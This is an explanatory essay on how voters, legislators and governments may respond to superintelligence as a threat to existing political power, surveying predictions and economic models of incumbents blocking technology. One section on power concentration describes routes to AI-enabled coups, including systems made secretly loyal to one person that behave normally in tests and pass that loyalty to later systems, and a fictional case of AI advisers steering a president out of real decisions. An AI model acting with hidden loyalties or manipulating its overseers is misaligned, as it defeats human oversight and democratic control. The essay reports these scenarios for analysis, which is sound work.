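# How the public and politicians react to superintelligence as a threat to existing power

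## The question and early predictions

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that substantially outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including research, strategy and persuasion. Most writing about it concerns safety, meaning whether people could control such a system and what would happen if they could not. But superintelligence could also weaken the people and institutions that now hold political power (the incumbents), because much of what governments, parties and armies do is strategy and persuasion, and a superintelligent system would do both better. For more than thirty years, people have made predictions about how voters, legislators and governments will respond to that prospect, and they still disagree.

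Incumbents who feel threatened by a technology can block it by using political power to stop its development or adoption. They can also impose an access restriction, a rule or decision that lets a system exist but limits who may use it. A government that blocks superintelligence gives up the benefits along with the dangers, while one that restricts access may be keeping the system for itself.

Superintelligence is less remote in late 2026 than it was when the predictions began. The strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's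 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The rebranding in that headline comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which US federal documents call all AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella found some agencies still writing "AI". A White House "Super Intelligence" competition for children is therefore about AI in general, and is no sign that officials think superintelligence has arrived.

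### Whether anyone can stop it

The oldest of the well-known predictions is that governments cannot stop superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected machines of greater than human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. The statistician I. J. Good had explained in the 1960s why such machines might improve very fast. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a still better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought politics could not prevent this, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

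The argument is that each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the next step only ensures that someone else takes it first. If that is correct, the bills some legislators have recently introduced to ban superintelligence would just give a rival the lead. Vinge thought milder measures would fail for the same reason. Engineers might build safety rules into a machine, but rules strict enough to work would also make it less capable than unrestricted machines, and competition would favor the dangerous ones.

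This argument is short for such a strong conclusion, and it assumes that governments could not agree on a ban and verify compliance. It also fits poorly with the rest of the paper, in which Vinge holds that nobody could confine a superintelligence and that human extinction is possible. A government that believed this would have a reason to hold back that has nothing to do with its rivals. The best reply on Vinge's behalf is that the gains come step by step, long before the dangerous end, so no government faces one obvious moment to stop.

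The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, holds a weaker version of Vinge's view. It argues that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down, and it proposes delaying it to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. That is a large concession, because if the world can coordinate on a delay of many years, some advances can be resisted. If Vinge's stronger version is right, governments that say they fear superintelligence will keep funding it, and bans will fail or go unenforced. Vinge says little about the threat to incumbents themselves. The closest he comes is repeating a joke by the engineer Eric Drexler, originally about nanotechnology, that governments with such tools might decide they no longer need citizens.

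Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who built what he called artificial brains, shared Vinge's view of the momentum behind intelligent machines but thought a mass political movement might stop it. In *The Artilect War*, a manuscript that became a book in 2005, de Garis (2001) expected rivalry between the United States and China to make the machines' rise seem unstoppable, since neither country's defense minister could let the other get ahead.

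De Garis imagined the movement starting in people's homes. Families would buy cleaning and babysitting robots, replace them every few years, and notice that each model was cleverer than the last. Eventually millions of owners would ask how clever the robots would get and whether someone should set a limit. De Garis called machines far above the human level "artilects" (artificial intellects). He thought the question of whether to build them would divide the twenty-first century as the question of who should own capital divided the twentieth. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects, almost as a religious duty. "Terrans" would refuse to accept any risk that artilects might exterminate humanity. "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves, and the Terrans would hate them as much as they hated the Cosmists.

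A later summary of de Garis's book *The Artilect War* gives the predicted order of events. Political parties form along these lines, and the debate turns nasty. People murder the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans then attack before artilects exist, because afterwards humans would be too weak to get rid of them. The Cosmists have anticipated the attack and armed themselves, and the war that follows, late in the century, kills billions.

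The evidence for this is uneven. The figure of billions is extrapolated from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which don't explain why anyone would fight over AI. The votes de Garis held at his lectures are more interesting. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and expected about 10% to be in favor, but usually 40% to 60% were. However, people who attend a lecture by a builder of artificial brains don't represent the public, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) compared the book to the premise of a science-fiction blockbuster. Even without the war, the book makes a testable prediction that as machines visibly improve, AI will become a question that defines parties, opinion will split fairly evenly, and some opponents will turn to sabotage and violence against the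 companies.

### Whether the state takes over or looks away

Vinge and de Garis treated the state mainly as a competitor or a battlefield. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), expected the state to seize the technology. Carrigan (2023) quotes the central passage in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies were paying little attention because nobody respectable believed superintelligence was near. Once prestigious scientists commonly believed it might be "just around the corner", the agencies would start watching the people working on it, and the state could promptly nationalize any project that got far enough. If political elites became convinced of the risk, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work.

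In this account, officials follow scientific opinion quite quickly. Carrigan, a sociologist, finds that politically naive, mainly because it assumes that technology firms are not already bound up with the national security state. If the firms are already partly inside it, a government could take control without anything that looks like nationalization, which would make evidence harder to find.

Bostrom also doubted that a government could stop all AI research, rather than just monitor the leading project, because the research needed only a personal computer. That reason is now out of date. The strongest systems use so much computing power and electricity that they are difficult to hide, as Leicht points out in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. This makes them easier to block or seize than Bostrom supposed. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online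 reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to steal everyone else's.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He made the prediction in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and expected superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. He thought the government's relationship with the leading labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, and did not expect soldiers to march into the laboratories. The labs might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge, while Congress appropriated trillions of dollars and a few hundred researchers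 moved to a secure site. Civilian uses would return to private companies once the initial danger had passed.

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for government control of superintelligence. It would be militarily decisive, private companies cannot keep Chinese spies out, and safety decisions during an intelligence explosion would resemble wartime decisions. He also thought it plausible that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could stage a coup against the US government. That fear is about domestic power and would exist even without a threat from China. He presents government control as democratic control of the most powerful weapon, but the risk of a coup also gives incumbents a reason to protect themselves.

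Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, but most of the chapter explains why a government project would be necessary, which is poor evidence that officials will start one. To argue that they will, he relies on precedent. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows; within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner concludes from both cases that the government acts late and clumsily, but does act. He expected a consensus among scientists to prompt action on AI, together with the exposure of Chinese espionage or a "warning shot", an incident that shows a danger without causing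 the full harm, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own.

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea of a government AGI project from Silicon Valley into the mainstream, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Such recommendations are weaker evidence for a prediction than they seem, since people who have read the prediction may be acting on it. Contracts, security vetting, mergers under pressure and military control of the best systems would be stronger evidence.

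Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, expected no such awakening. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when seated with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes this more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

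Yudkowsky argued that there will be signs that AGI is coming but no clear alarm. When a computer does something impressive, experts can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as they did with chess after 1997. Even the experts closest to a breakthrough don't reliably see it coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. Yudkowsky also proposes a "law of continued failure", under which a country foolish enough to use a nine-digit number as the password to everyone's bank account will not become sensible when a hundred million of those numbers leak. He and Aschenbrenner both expect governments to be unprepared, but Aschenbrenner thinks a bad enough shock will make them act, while Yudkowsky thinks they will keep failing in the same way.

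Three students in a room are a weak model of a government, which employs people to raise alarms. Yudkowsky was also writing mostly about scientists and society at large, and mentioned officials only in passing. He allowed that the public might panic by coincidence, for bad reasons and about minor dangers, but his view rules out a timely and competent response. If he is right, one would expect experts to keep disagreeing in public until very late, officials to cite the disagreement as a reason to wait, and alarming incidents to pass without lasting changes in policy.

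*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies this to Washington. It cites an unnamed policy adviser who said that, as of June 2025, Congress generally did not believe AI companies that openly say they are building superintelligence, with some important exceptions. This account is secondhand and comes from people arguing for a position. The page also suggests a mechanism other than embarrassment. Politicians assume that engineers will solve the problem, while people in the industry assume that regulators will, so each group has a reason to do nothing. Bostrom's earlier book also allows for a total intelligence failure, in which the subject becomes taboo for officials or industry lobbyists persuade them not to worry.

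### Whether the politics has come too early

All four predictions treat superintelligence as something politicians ought to be thinking about. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought they were thinking about it too much by 2023. The British prime minister had spoken of the threat, and the subject had come up in Congress and at the UN Security Council. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), he objected that the alarm rested on doubtful assumptions, chiefly that more data and computing power would keep producing better systems. Progress since then has badly weakened that objection, but his account of the political effects does not depend on it.

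One effect is to draw attention away from present harms. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then in existence, so they largely exempted products already on sale. The licensing scheme that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to Congress had the same gap. O'Shaughnessy also worried that licenses for training advanced AI would burden small firms and open-source developers more than large companies, and that belief in imminent superintelligence could lead the United States to restrict technology exports to China more harshly than the benefits justified. Once AI becomes a matter of national security, decisions move to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have no seat. Fear of superintelligence may therefore strengthen some of those who already hold power,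 including large companies and security agencies, well before any machine threatens them. If so, we should expect those groups to help promote that fear.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, accepts that superintelligence may come and that states could shape it, but argues that serious politics about it can begin only after companies have deployed human-level AI widely. Until then, the issue matters little to voters compared with other issues, and proposals as large as the problem sound absurd. Policymakers also know too little about the later systems to write good rules for them. Leicht concludes that most detailed plans for superintelligence are premature, and that the years between human-level AI and superintelligence will be the most dangerous time in AI policy.

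Leicht warns that human-level AI may badly disrupt politics before the important decisions arrive. Office workers in every region could lose their jobs at once, including wealthy people who vote and know how to make themselves heard. They could demand anything from a crackdown on AI to welfare schemes that no state can sustain. Countries without access to the best systems could fall behind quickly, and some might attack a rival before its lead became permanent, as Leicht thinks Germany did in 1914. Legislators who struggled to understand social media would be getting urgent warnings on every subject, with no good way to tell which ones mattered. Leicht therefore wants people to work now on jobs, wider access to AI and the competence of governments. On this view, the first large public reaction would be about work and inequality, with superintelligence a side issue at most. The argument assumes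 a gap of some years between human-level AI and superintelligence, and Leicht says it is not meant for people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion.

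## Arguments that superintelligence would weaken political institutions

How hard incumbents fight superintelligence should depend on how they think it would affect them. Writers describe three ways it could weaken them. The state could stop needing its citizens. A few people with a huge AI workforce could take over the state, or leave it with nothing important to decide. Or AI could spread so widely that the state could no longer govern. Each danger would hurt different groups, so each is likely to have different opponents, and the arguments for the three dangers partly contradict one another. Most of these arguments require only AI that does nearly all work as well as people do, though superintelligence would make the effects stronger.

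### A state that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments look after their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices, which gives people bargaining power. The paper draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive. A state that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

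Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over states and economies as AI replaces the people they depended on. It can happen without anyone planning it, because governments and companies replace people when AI does the job better, and those that refuse fall behind their rivals.

The tax argument depends on what happens to wages. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) models this with simple equations. In an industrial economy, output is *Y = A F(K, L)*, where *A* is technology, *K* is capital such as factories, and *L* is labor. Companies can build more factories but can't produce more workers, so labor is scarce, and wages have risen with output, about twentyfold in advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution. Once machines can do everything workers can, the equation becomes *Y = A F(K, L + M)*, where *M* is AI computing power and robots.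 Machines can then replace workers, so nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. Output can then grow very fast while wages fall. Korinek assumes that robots able to do any physical work arrive soon after AGI. If they come much later, plumbers and soldiers will keep their bargaining power longer than accountants.

In such an economy, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, and a government would gain less from educating its people or keeping them healthy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens' work. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the ruler can use the oil money to keep the army and the social elite loyal.

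Soldiers and police also restrain a government because they come from the population. If a government treats the population badly enough, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated weapons would let a government use force without relying on people who might have relatives in the crowd, and good enough surveillance could let it break up protests before they grew. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research finding that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped to quell it.

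The legal system could change in a similar way. Human judges and officials now apply the law with some discretion. If AI systems drafted statutes, interpreted them and decided cases, the law might become too complicated for anyone, including legislators, to use without an AI system's help. Legislators would still vote, but they would ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law meant.

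In this account, voters, soldiers, judges and civil servants lose power first, while presidents and ministers lose it last and may even gain power for some years. As long as these leaders control the AI systems, they have a workforce that does not strike, take bribes or build rival centers of power. This gives the people best placed to stop the process the least reason to do so until late. Early resistance would probably come from workers, public-sector unions and the legislators who answer to them.

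A government could try to repair the damage by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed anything from them except votes.

### Whether the vote would be enough

Votes are a large exception, because if elections stay free, a government that ignores its citizens can lose office whether or not it needs their taxes. The best reply is that AI could also make votes easier to influence. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models an elite that can pay to change public opinion. In each period, the elite wants one of two policies, depending on circumstances that change at random, and needs the support of half the public to enact it. Costs rise faster than the number of people persuaded, so persuading 20% of the public costs more than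 twice as much as persuading 10%.

The main result is that such an elite never moves opinion further from an even split, and often moves it closer. Suppose 70% of the public backs the policy the elite wants today, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy tomorrow. Suppose also that there are only two equally important periods, that costs grow with the square of the shift in opinion, and that the policy is worth the expense. The elite then does best by paying to shrink its own majority to about 63%. It will have fewer people to win over if its wishes change, which cuts its expected spending on persuasion by a third. When persuasion is cheaper, opinion drifts toward an even split faster.

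The result is less clear when two opposed elites take turns in power. A rival can easily tip an evenly divided public back, so each side may prefer to build a solid majority that the other would find too hard to undo. Better persuasion technology can then make society either more or less divided. In both versions, though, the people in power choose public opinion, so elections are no longer an independent check on them.

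All this assumes that AI persuasion works well enough to matter. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed the early trials in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024). In one, messages written by the language model GPT-3 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2–4%. The models persuaded people roughly as well as human writers. Three studies tested whether tailoring messages to the reader made them more persuasive, and none found a significant gain. Conversation worked better, and three rounds of it reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, an effect that could last two months.

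Those models were far weaker than today's, so the trials are weak evidence about the upper limit. A bigger weakness in the argument is that opposition parties and newspapers can use the same technology, as can voters through their own AI assistants. Kunievsky's one-elite result applies best where the government can keep these groups from using it.

### A small group that needs no one's cooperation

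Seizing a modern state has always required many people to go along with it, and AI could remove that requirement. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone who leads that many people has to convince them that the project is at least acceptable, which someone with a large enough AI workforce would not need to do. This could lead to power concentration, in which a very small group controls most political and economic decisions.

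The most direct way superintelligence could weaken political institutions is through a military coup carried out by machines. 80,000 Hours describes several ways for a small group to get control of enough military AI. An army might train its systems to obey a particular official instead of the law. A developer might make systems secretly loyal to someone, so that they behaved normally in tests and passed the loyalty on to later systems they helped build. A company or country with a strong lead in hacking might break into many systems at once. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but that record comes from human armies and may not hold for automated ones. A coup also doesn't need a large force. In the past, a few battalions have taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

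A group could also win control without force. 80,000 Hours tells a fictional story in which the US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block the company's next merger, the AI advisers forecast economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. The president stays in office but no longer decides anything important. The story is an illustration, not proof, but it counts against Leopold Aschenbrenner's hope that a government project would guard against a company coup, because the company in the story gains control of the government through such a project.

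Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a slower economic route. In this scenario, the US government tries to keep up with China by exempting AI companies from rules on land, energy and copyright, and by giving them money and security. With cheap capital, the companies buy up their suppliers. They also raise prices for customers who have laid off their staff and cannot easily go back. As jobs disappear, income tax revenue falls just when more people need welfare. The government has to strike a deal with the AI companies to fund its basic functions, which gives them a say in how it spends the money. The AI companies could also punish a firm, or a whole country, by cutting off its AI.

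Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. He thinks the risk would shrink if advanced AI became cheap to build, as the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 suggested it might. Even if AI were cheap, a rich family whose robots grew its food and built its houses would need nobody else. Other people would then lack the claim that peasants and servants had on a feudal lord, who depended on their work. The family would also buy and sell nothing, so the state would have no transactions to tax.

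If a company or an official used superintelligence to seize power, most of today's powerful people would lose, including elected leaders, generals and the heads of rival companies. 80,000 Hours expects them to "fight tooth and nail", and this threat gives incumbents their strongest motive to act early. However, measures that guard against one group can help another. Closer government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a president who took control of the strongest systems, or restricted access to them, was preventing a coup or preparing one.

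Several things could prevent this. AI that improves AI may not give anyone a lasting lead, in which case rivals will catch up. Voters, courts and the press may react in time. People who want to seize power may also hesitate to rely on AI they do not trust, since it could act against them. Research on making AI reliably obedient reduces the danger from AI itself, but it would also remove this deterrent.

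### A state that cannot keep up

Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher, worries more about everyone having AI. In the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he imagines that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, line their walls with lead, or accept a government that bans the glasses and inspects everyone's eyewear. They could not just agree not to use the glasses, because each person gains from having a pair even if everyone would prefer a world without them. Hammond thinks AI is close to being such a technology.

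He borrows a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to protect people and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AI could push a country out of the corridor, either toward a state with total control (a "despotic Leviathan") or toward one that cannot keep order (an "absent Leviathan").

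Hammond's second Foundation for American Innovation essay gives two reasons to expect a liberal government to lose power, even though AI makes officials much easier to supervise. The first is that constitutional rights prevent the government from using much of what AI offers. For example, the Fifth Amendment protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, so a reliable AI lie detector would be more useful to an employer than to a prosecutor. The second is that private organizations adopt new technology faster than governments do. Easier supervision could still strengthen the state. Hammond cites research that found the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 partly because railroads and the telegraph made distant officials easier to supervise.

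The third Foundation for American Innovation essay gives a timeline of how this could happen in a United States that barely reforms. Around 2030, AI lobbyists flood Congress with emails and calls. Every legislator has some interest group whose survival is at stake, and they introduce many hasty bills that don't pass. In the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so more disputes go to private arbitration. AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and revenue falls. Regulators can follow only a small part of the economy, and consumers start to trust private rating systems more. By 2040, much of the country is a patchwork of company towns and gated districts with their own security.

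Hammond calls this informed speculation. His best precedent is ride-hailing in New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years and control of the market passed from a public commission to private companies. But in 2018 the city took back some control by capping the number of ride-hailing vehicles, which suggests a government can fall behind for some years and still recover.

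Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) give a more balanced account in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, arguing that AI would give stronger tools both to governments and to people trying to evade them. Governments can regulate only what they can see, and AI would let them see far more. But it would also help people hide behind tangled company structures and false identities, and billions of AI agents would produce more activity than anyone could follow. They call this an arms race and do not predict a winner. They also suggest that if an AI "digital twin" could accurately state each citizen's views on every bill, voters might wonder why they needed a representative.

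When AI spreads in this way, the state loses power, and so do regulators, judges, tax collectors and legislators of every party. Companies, rich communities and armed groups gain it. Officials therefore have a shared reason to resist. In his Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond predicts that once governments realize that AI threatens their sovereignty, "they will be tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". He saw an early sign of this in China's draft rules of 2023, which required security reviews for chatbots and banned content that subverts state power. He advises governments to adopt AI quickly and give up the functions it makes obsolete.

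### Where the arguments conflict

The clearest disagreement is over whether AI would make governments richer or poorer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that lives on AI profits and can ignore its citizens. Hammond's government grows poor, and Carvalho's has to bargain with companies for funds. The outcome depends largely on whether a state can tax AI as it would tax oil. That would be difficult because software, unlike an oil field, can be moved abroad. An AI company can put its software in a tax haven and charge its foreign branches for using it, so that they report little profit. Carvalho therefore expects governments outside the United States to have the most trouble taxing AI. The United States could become something like a rentier state while other countries lose the means to pay for pensions.

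The writers also disagree about who should have the technology. 80,000 Hours wants companies to share the best AI widely when that is safe, and at least with bodies such as Congress and independent auditors when it isn't, so that no group gets far ahead. But the Foundation for American Innovation series warns that if dangerous abilities spread faster than defenses, people may demand the surveillance state that supporters of open access fear most. Limiting access reduces the risk of disorder but increases the risk that whoever keeps access will take over. Nobody has shown which risk is larger, and the answer may change as systems become cheaper or more dangerous.

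Weakened political institutions could also lead to concentrated power. A government that was losing power might, out of fear, seize the strongest AI systems to restore order, and then find that it no longer needed its citizens' cooperation.

Carvalho thinks politicians will not try to stop AI even if it threatens them, partly because of China and partly because they need the economic growth. US federal debt was about $36 trillion when he wrote, and the Treasury estimated the government's unfunded promises over the next 75 years at $79.5 trillion, nearly all for Social Security and Medicare. Politicians who blocked AI to protect their positions might still lose them if the government could not fund the pensions it had promised. Economists have modeled this sort of choice, in which a ruler weighs a richer country against a greater chance of being replaced.

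### Oil-rich democracies and the time to adapt

The rentier-state comparison is strongest for countries that were never democratic. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it still is one. Venezuela had elected governments from 1958, funded largely by oil, but four decades later an elected president began to dismantle the checks on his power. It is unclear how much oil contributed to this. The two cases suggest that easy revenue alone need not destroy an established democracy, and that habits, courts and parties make some difference.

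Oil states are only a partial test of this argument. Norwegians went on working and paying taxes after the country found oil in 1969, and every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. AI could remove a government's need for workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once, which no oil state has experienced. The comparison therefore supports the claim that governments tend to listen less to people they need less, but it does not show that elections would fail.

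Another objection is that institutions will have time to adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a capability from using it throughout an economy, which happens only as fast as people and organizations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI follows the same pattern, legislators will see its effects one sector at a time and can respond to each.

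Bullock and colleagues accept that this lag exists. They blame old computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff, restrictive employers and a lack of public trust. In one case they cite, an AI system identified fraudulent firms for a government, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department was still slow to act because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

That example shows why slow adoption is only partly reassuring. Slow adoption makes a sudden takeover less likely, since a group cannot stage a coup with military AI that the army has not yet installed. But if governments are slower than everyone else, as the tax department was, that is the delay Hammond fears. The lag may also shrink. Hammond expects general AI systems to learn jobs by watching workers, which would remove much of the difficulty of integrating them.

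Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment already assumes slow change, so the prospect of slow change does not answer it. Their argument depends on whether people use the time to respond, and the response to industrialization is a poor guide to whether they will. Carvalho notes that Western governments built welfare states after industrialization largely because they feared socialist revolution, and that elites accepted reform partly because strikes and riots disrupted production. Workers won those protections while employers and armies still needed their labor and service. If AI replaces workers and soldiers before they have secured new protections, they will have to rely on the vote and on politicians who may by then have other sources of money and force.

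## When rulers block a technology that threatens them

Some technologies make a country richer and its government easier to replace. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2002; final version in the *American Political Science Review*, 2006) models how a ruler decides whether to allow such a technology. The aim was to explain why some nineteenth-century governments let industry grow while others, including Russia and Austria-Hungary, resisted it. The emperors of those two countries held up railways because they feared revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation is the political replacement effect, a ruler's reluctance to allow an innovation that makes losing power more likely, even if it makes society richer.

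The name comes from an older idea in economics. A monopolist has less reason than a newcomer to invent a better product, because the new product would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. Similarly, a ruler who innovates can destroy their own political advantage.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the people who gain from a new technology cannot credibly promise to pay a ruler to accept it, even when society gains more than the ruler loses. Once the ruler has lost power, the winners have no reason to keep paying.

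Their theory also differs from the common view that interest groups block whatever costs them money. A group that loses income but keeps control of the state can tax the winners to recover its losses. British landowners kept their political power and did not resist industrialization, although it lowered the value of their land. The theory therefore predicts that the fiercest opposition to superintelligence will come from people who expect to lose power, who may not be the ones expecting to lose money.

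### The ruler's decision

The model repeats the same six steps in every period:

1. The country starts with a level of technology, *A*, which is also what each citizen produces.
2. The ruler decides whether to adopt an innovation. It costs nothing and multiplies output by *α* (alpha), so *α* = 1.1 means 10% more.
3. Chance determines how much it would cost the country to replace the ruler.
4. The citizens see this cost and either keep the ruler or choose a new one.
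5. A new ruler decides whether to adopt the innovation.
6. Whoever is now in power sets the tax rate.

A ruler who loses power gets nothing from then on. Newcomers always adopt the technology, because they have no old advantage to protect. Rulers always tax at the highest rate that doesn't push people into informal work, so their revenue is a fixed share of output.

The cost of replacing a ruler who has adopted the innovation averages *μ* (mu), measured as a share of output. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of that average. It can be negative, since replacing an incompetent ruler may benefit the country. A high *μ* means a large incumbency advantage, and a *μ* near zero means fierce political competition. If the ruler has refused the innovation, the average cost is *γμ*, where *γ* (gamma) is at least 1 and measures how much the innovation erodes the ruler's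 advantage. At *γ* = 2, adopting the innovation halves the advantage.

If a ruler adopts the new technology, citizens will have it whoever governs, so they replace the ruler only when the cost of doing so is below zero. The ruler survives with probability 1/2 + *μ*. If the ruler refuses the technology, citizens can get it by choosing someone else, so they will replace the ruler at a cost of up to *α* − 1. The ruler then survives with probability 1/2 + *γμ* − (*α* − 1). Refusing therefore preserves the ruler's old advantage but gives the public a reason to want a different ruler.

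The ruler adopts if

*α* · P[1/2 + *μ*] ≥ P[1/2 + *γμ* − (*α* − 1)]

where P keeps each value between 0 and 1, because these are probabilities. The left side is the chance of surviving after adoption, multiplied by the gain in output. The right side is the chance of surviving after a refusal.

Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons why innovation might erode a ruler's advantage. First, it may enrich rivals, who then use the money to seek power. Second, it may move the danger to new places. A ruler with 30,000 soldiers who knows which three of ten regions are restless can station 10,000 in each. If a new technology makes it impossible to tell which three will rebel next, the ruler has to spread the soldiers across all ten, with 3,000 in each. Third, rulers won power because they suited the conditions of the time, and new conditions may suit someone else.

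All three could apply to superintelligence. AI companies would grow rich, opposition could come from professions that have never rebelled, and skill at persuasion would no longer set politicians apart. The argument about soldiers could also go the other way, because AI surveillance, unlike steam engines, might show a ruler where the next revolt will start.

### Why partly secure rulers block

The table compares three rulers, using illustrative figures in which an innovation raises output by 10% (*α* = 1.1) and *γ* is 1.8. Values are relative to that of being certain to keep power with the old technology, which is set to 1.

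| Incumbency advantage (*μ*) | Chance of surviving if the ruler adopts | Value of adopting | Chance of surviving, and value, if the ruler refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.49 | Adopts |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Adopts |

The weakest ruler has almost no advantage to lose, and blocking the technology would only anger the public. The strongest is safe either way and accepts it for the extra revenue. The ruler in the middle refuses, because accepting would mean giving up 14 percentage points of safety for 10% more output. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that partly entrenched rulers, who have real power but could lose it, are the ones likely to resist change.

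With these figures, rulers block when *μ* is between about 0.21 and 0.41. They would have a 71% to 91% chance of surviving adoption, so they block a technology that would probably not have removed them from power. Blocking only slows the technology, because the middle ruler falls in 6% of periods and the successor adopts it. The successor then has an advantage to protect and blocks the next innovation, so one improvement gets through about every 17 periods.

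In Acemoglu and Robinson's reading of history, the nineteenth-century United States was at the competitive end, Britain and later Germany were at the secure end, and Russia and Austria-Hungary were in between. This pattern fits their theory, but they have no independent measure of how secure each government was. Imperial China and the Ottoman Empire look like very secure regimes that still resisted change. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were less safe than they seemed, since Ottoman sultans were often deposed, or that they would have lost an unusually large part of their advantage through innovation. Both replies are plausible, but a theory with two unmeasured quantities can fit almost any outcome, and the two economists themselves call for better measures.

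Britain's aristocracy did lose power in the end, and Acemoglu and Robinson ask why it did not see this coming and block industry. Part of their answer is that the loss was gradual, and the aristocracy kept control for about a century by making concessions. Incumbents may therefore tolerate a technology that will eventually displace their class, as long as it does so slowly.

### A gain as large as superintelligence

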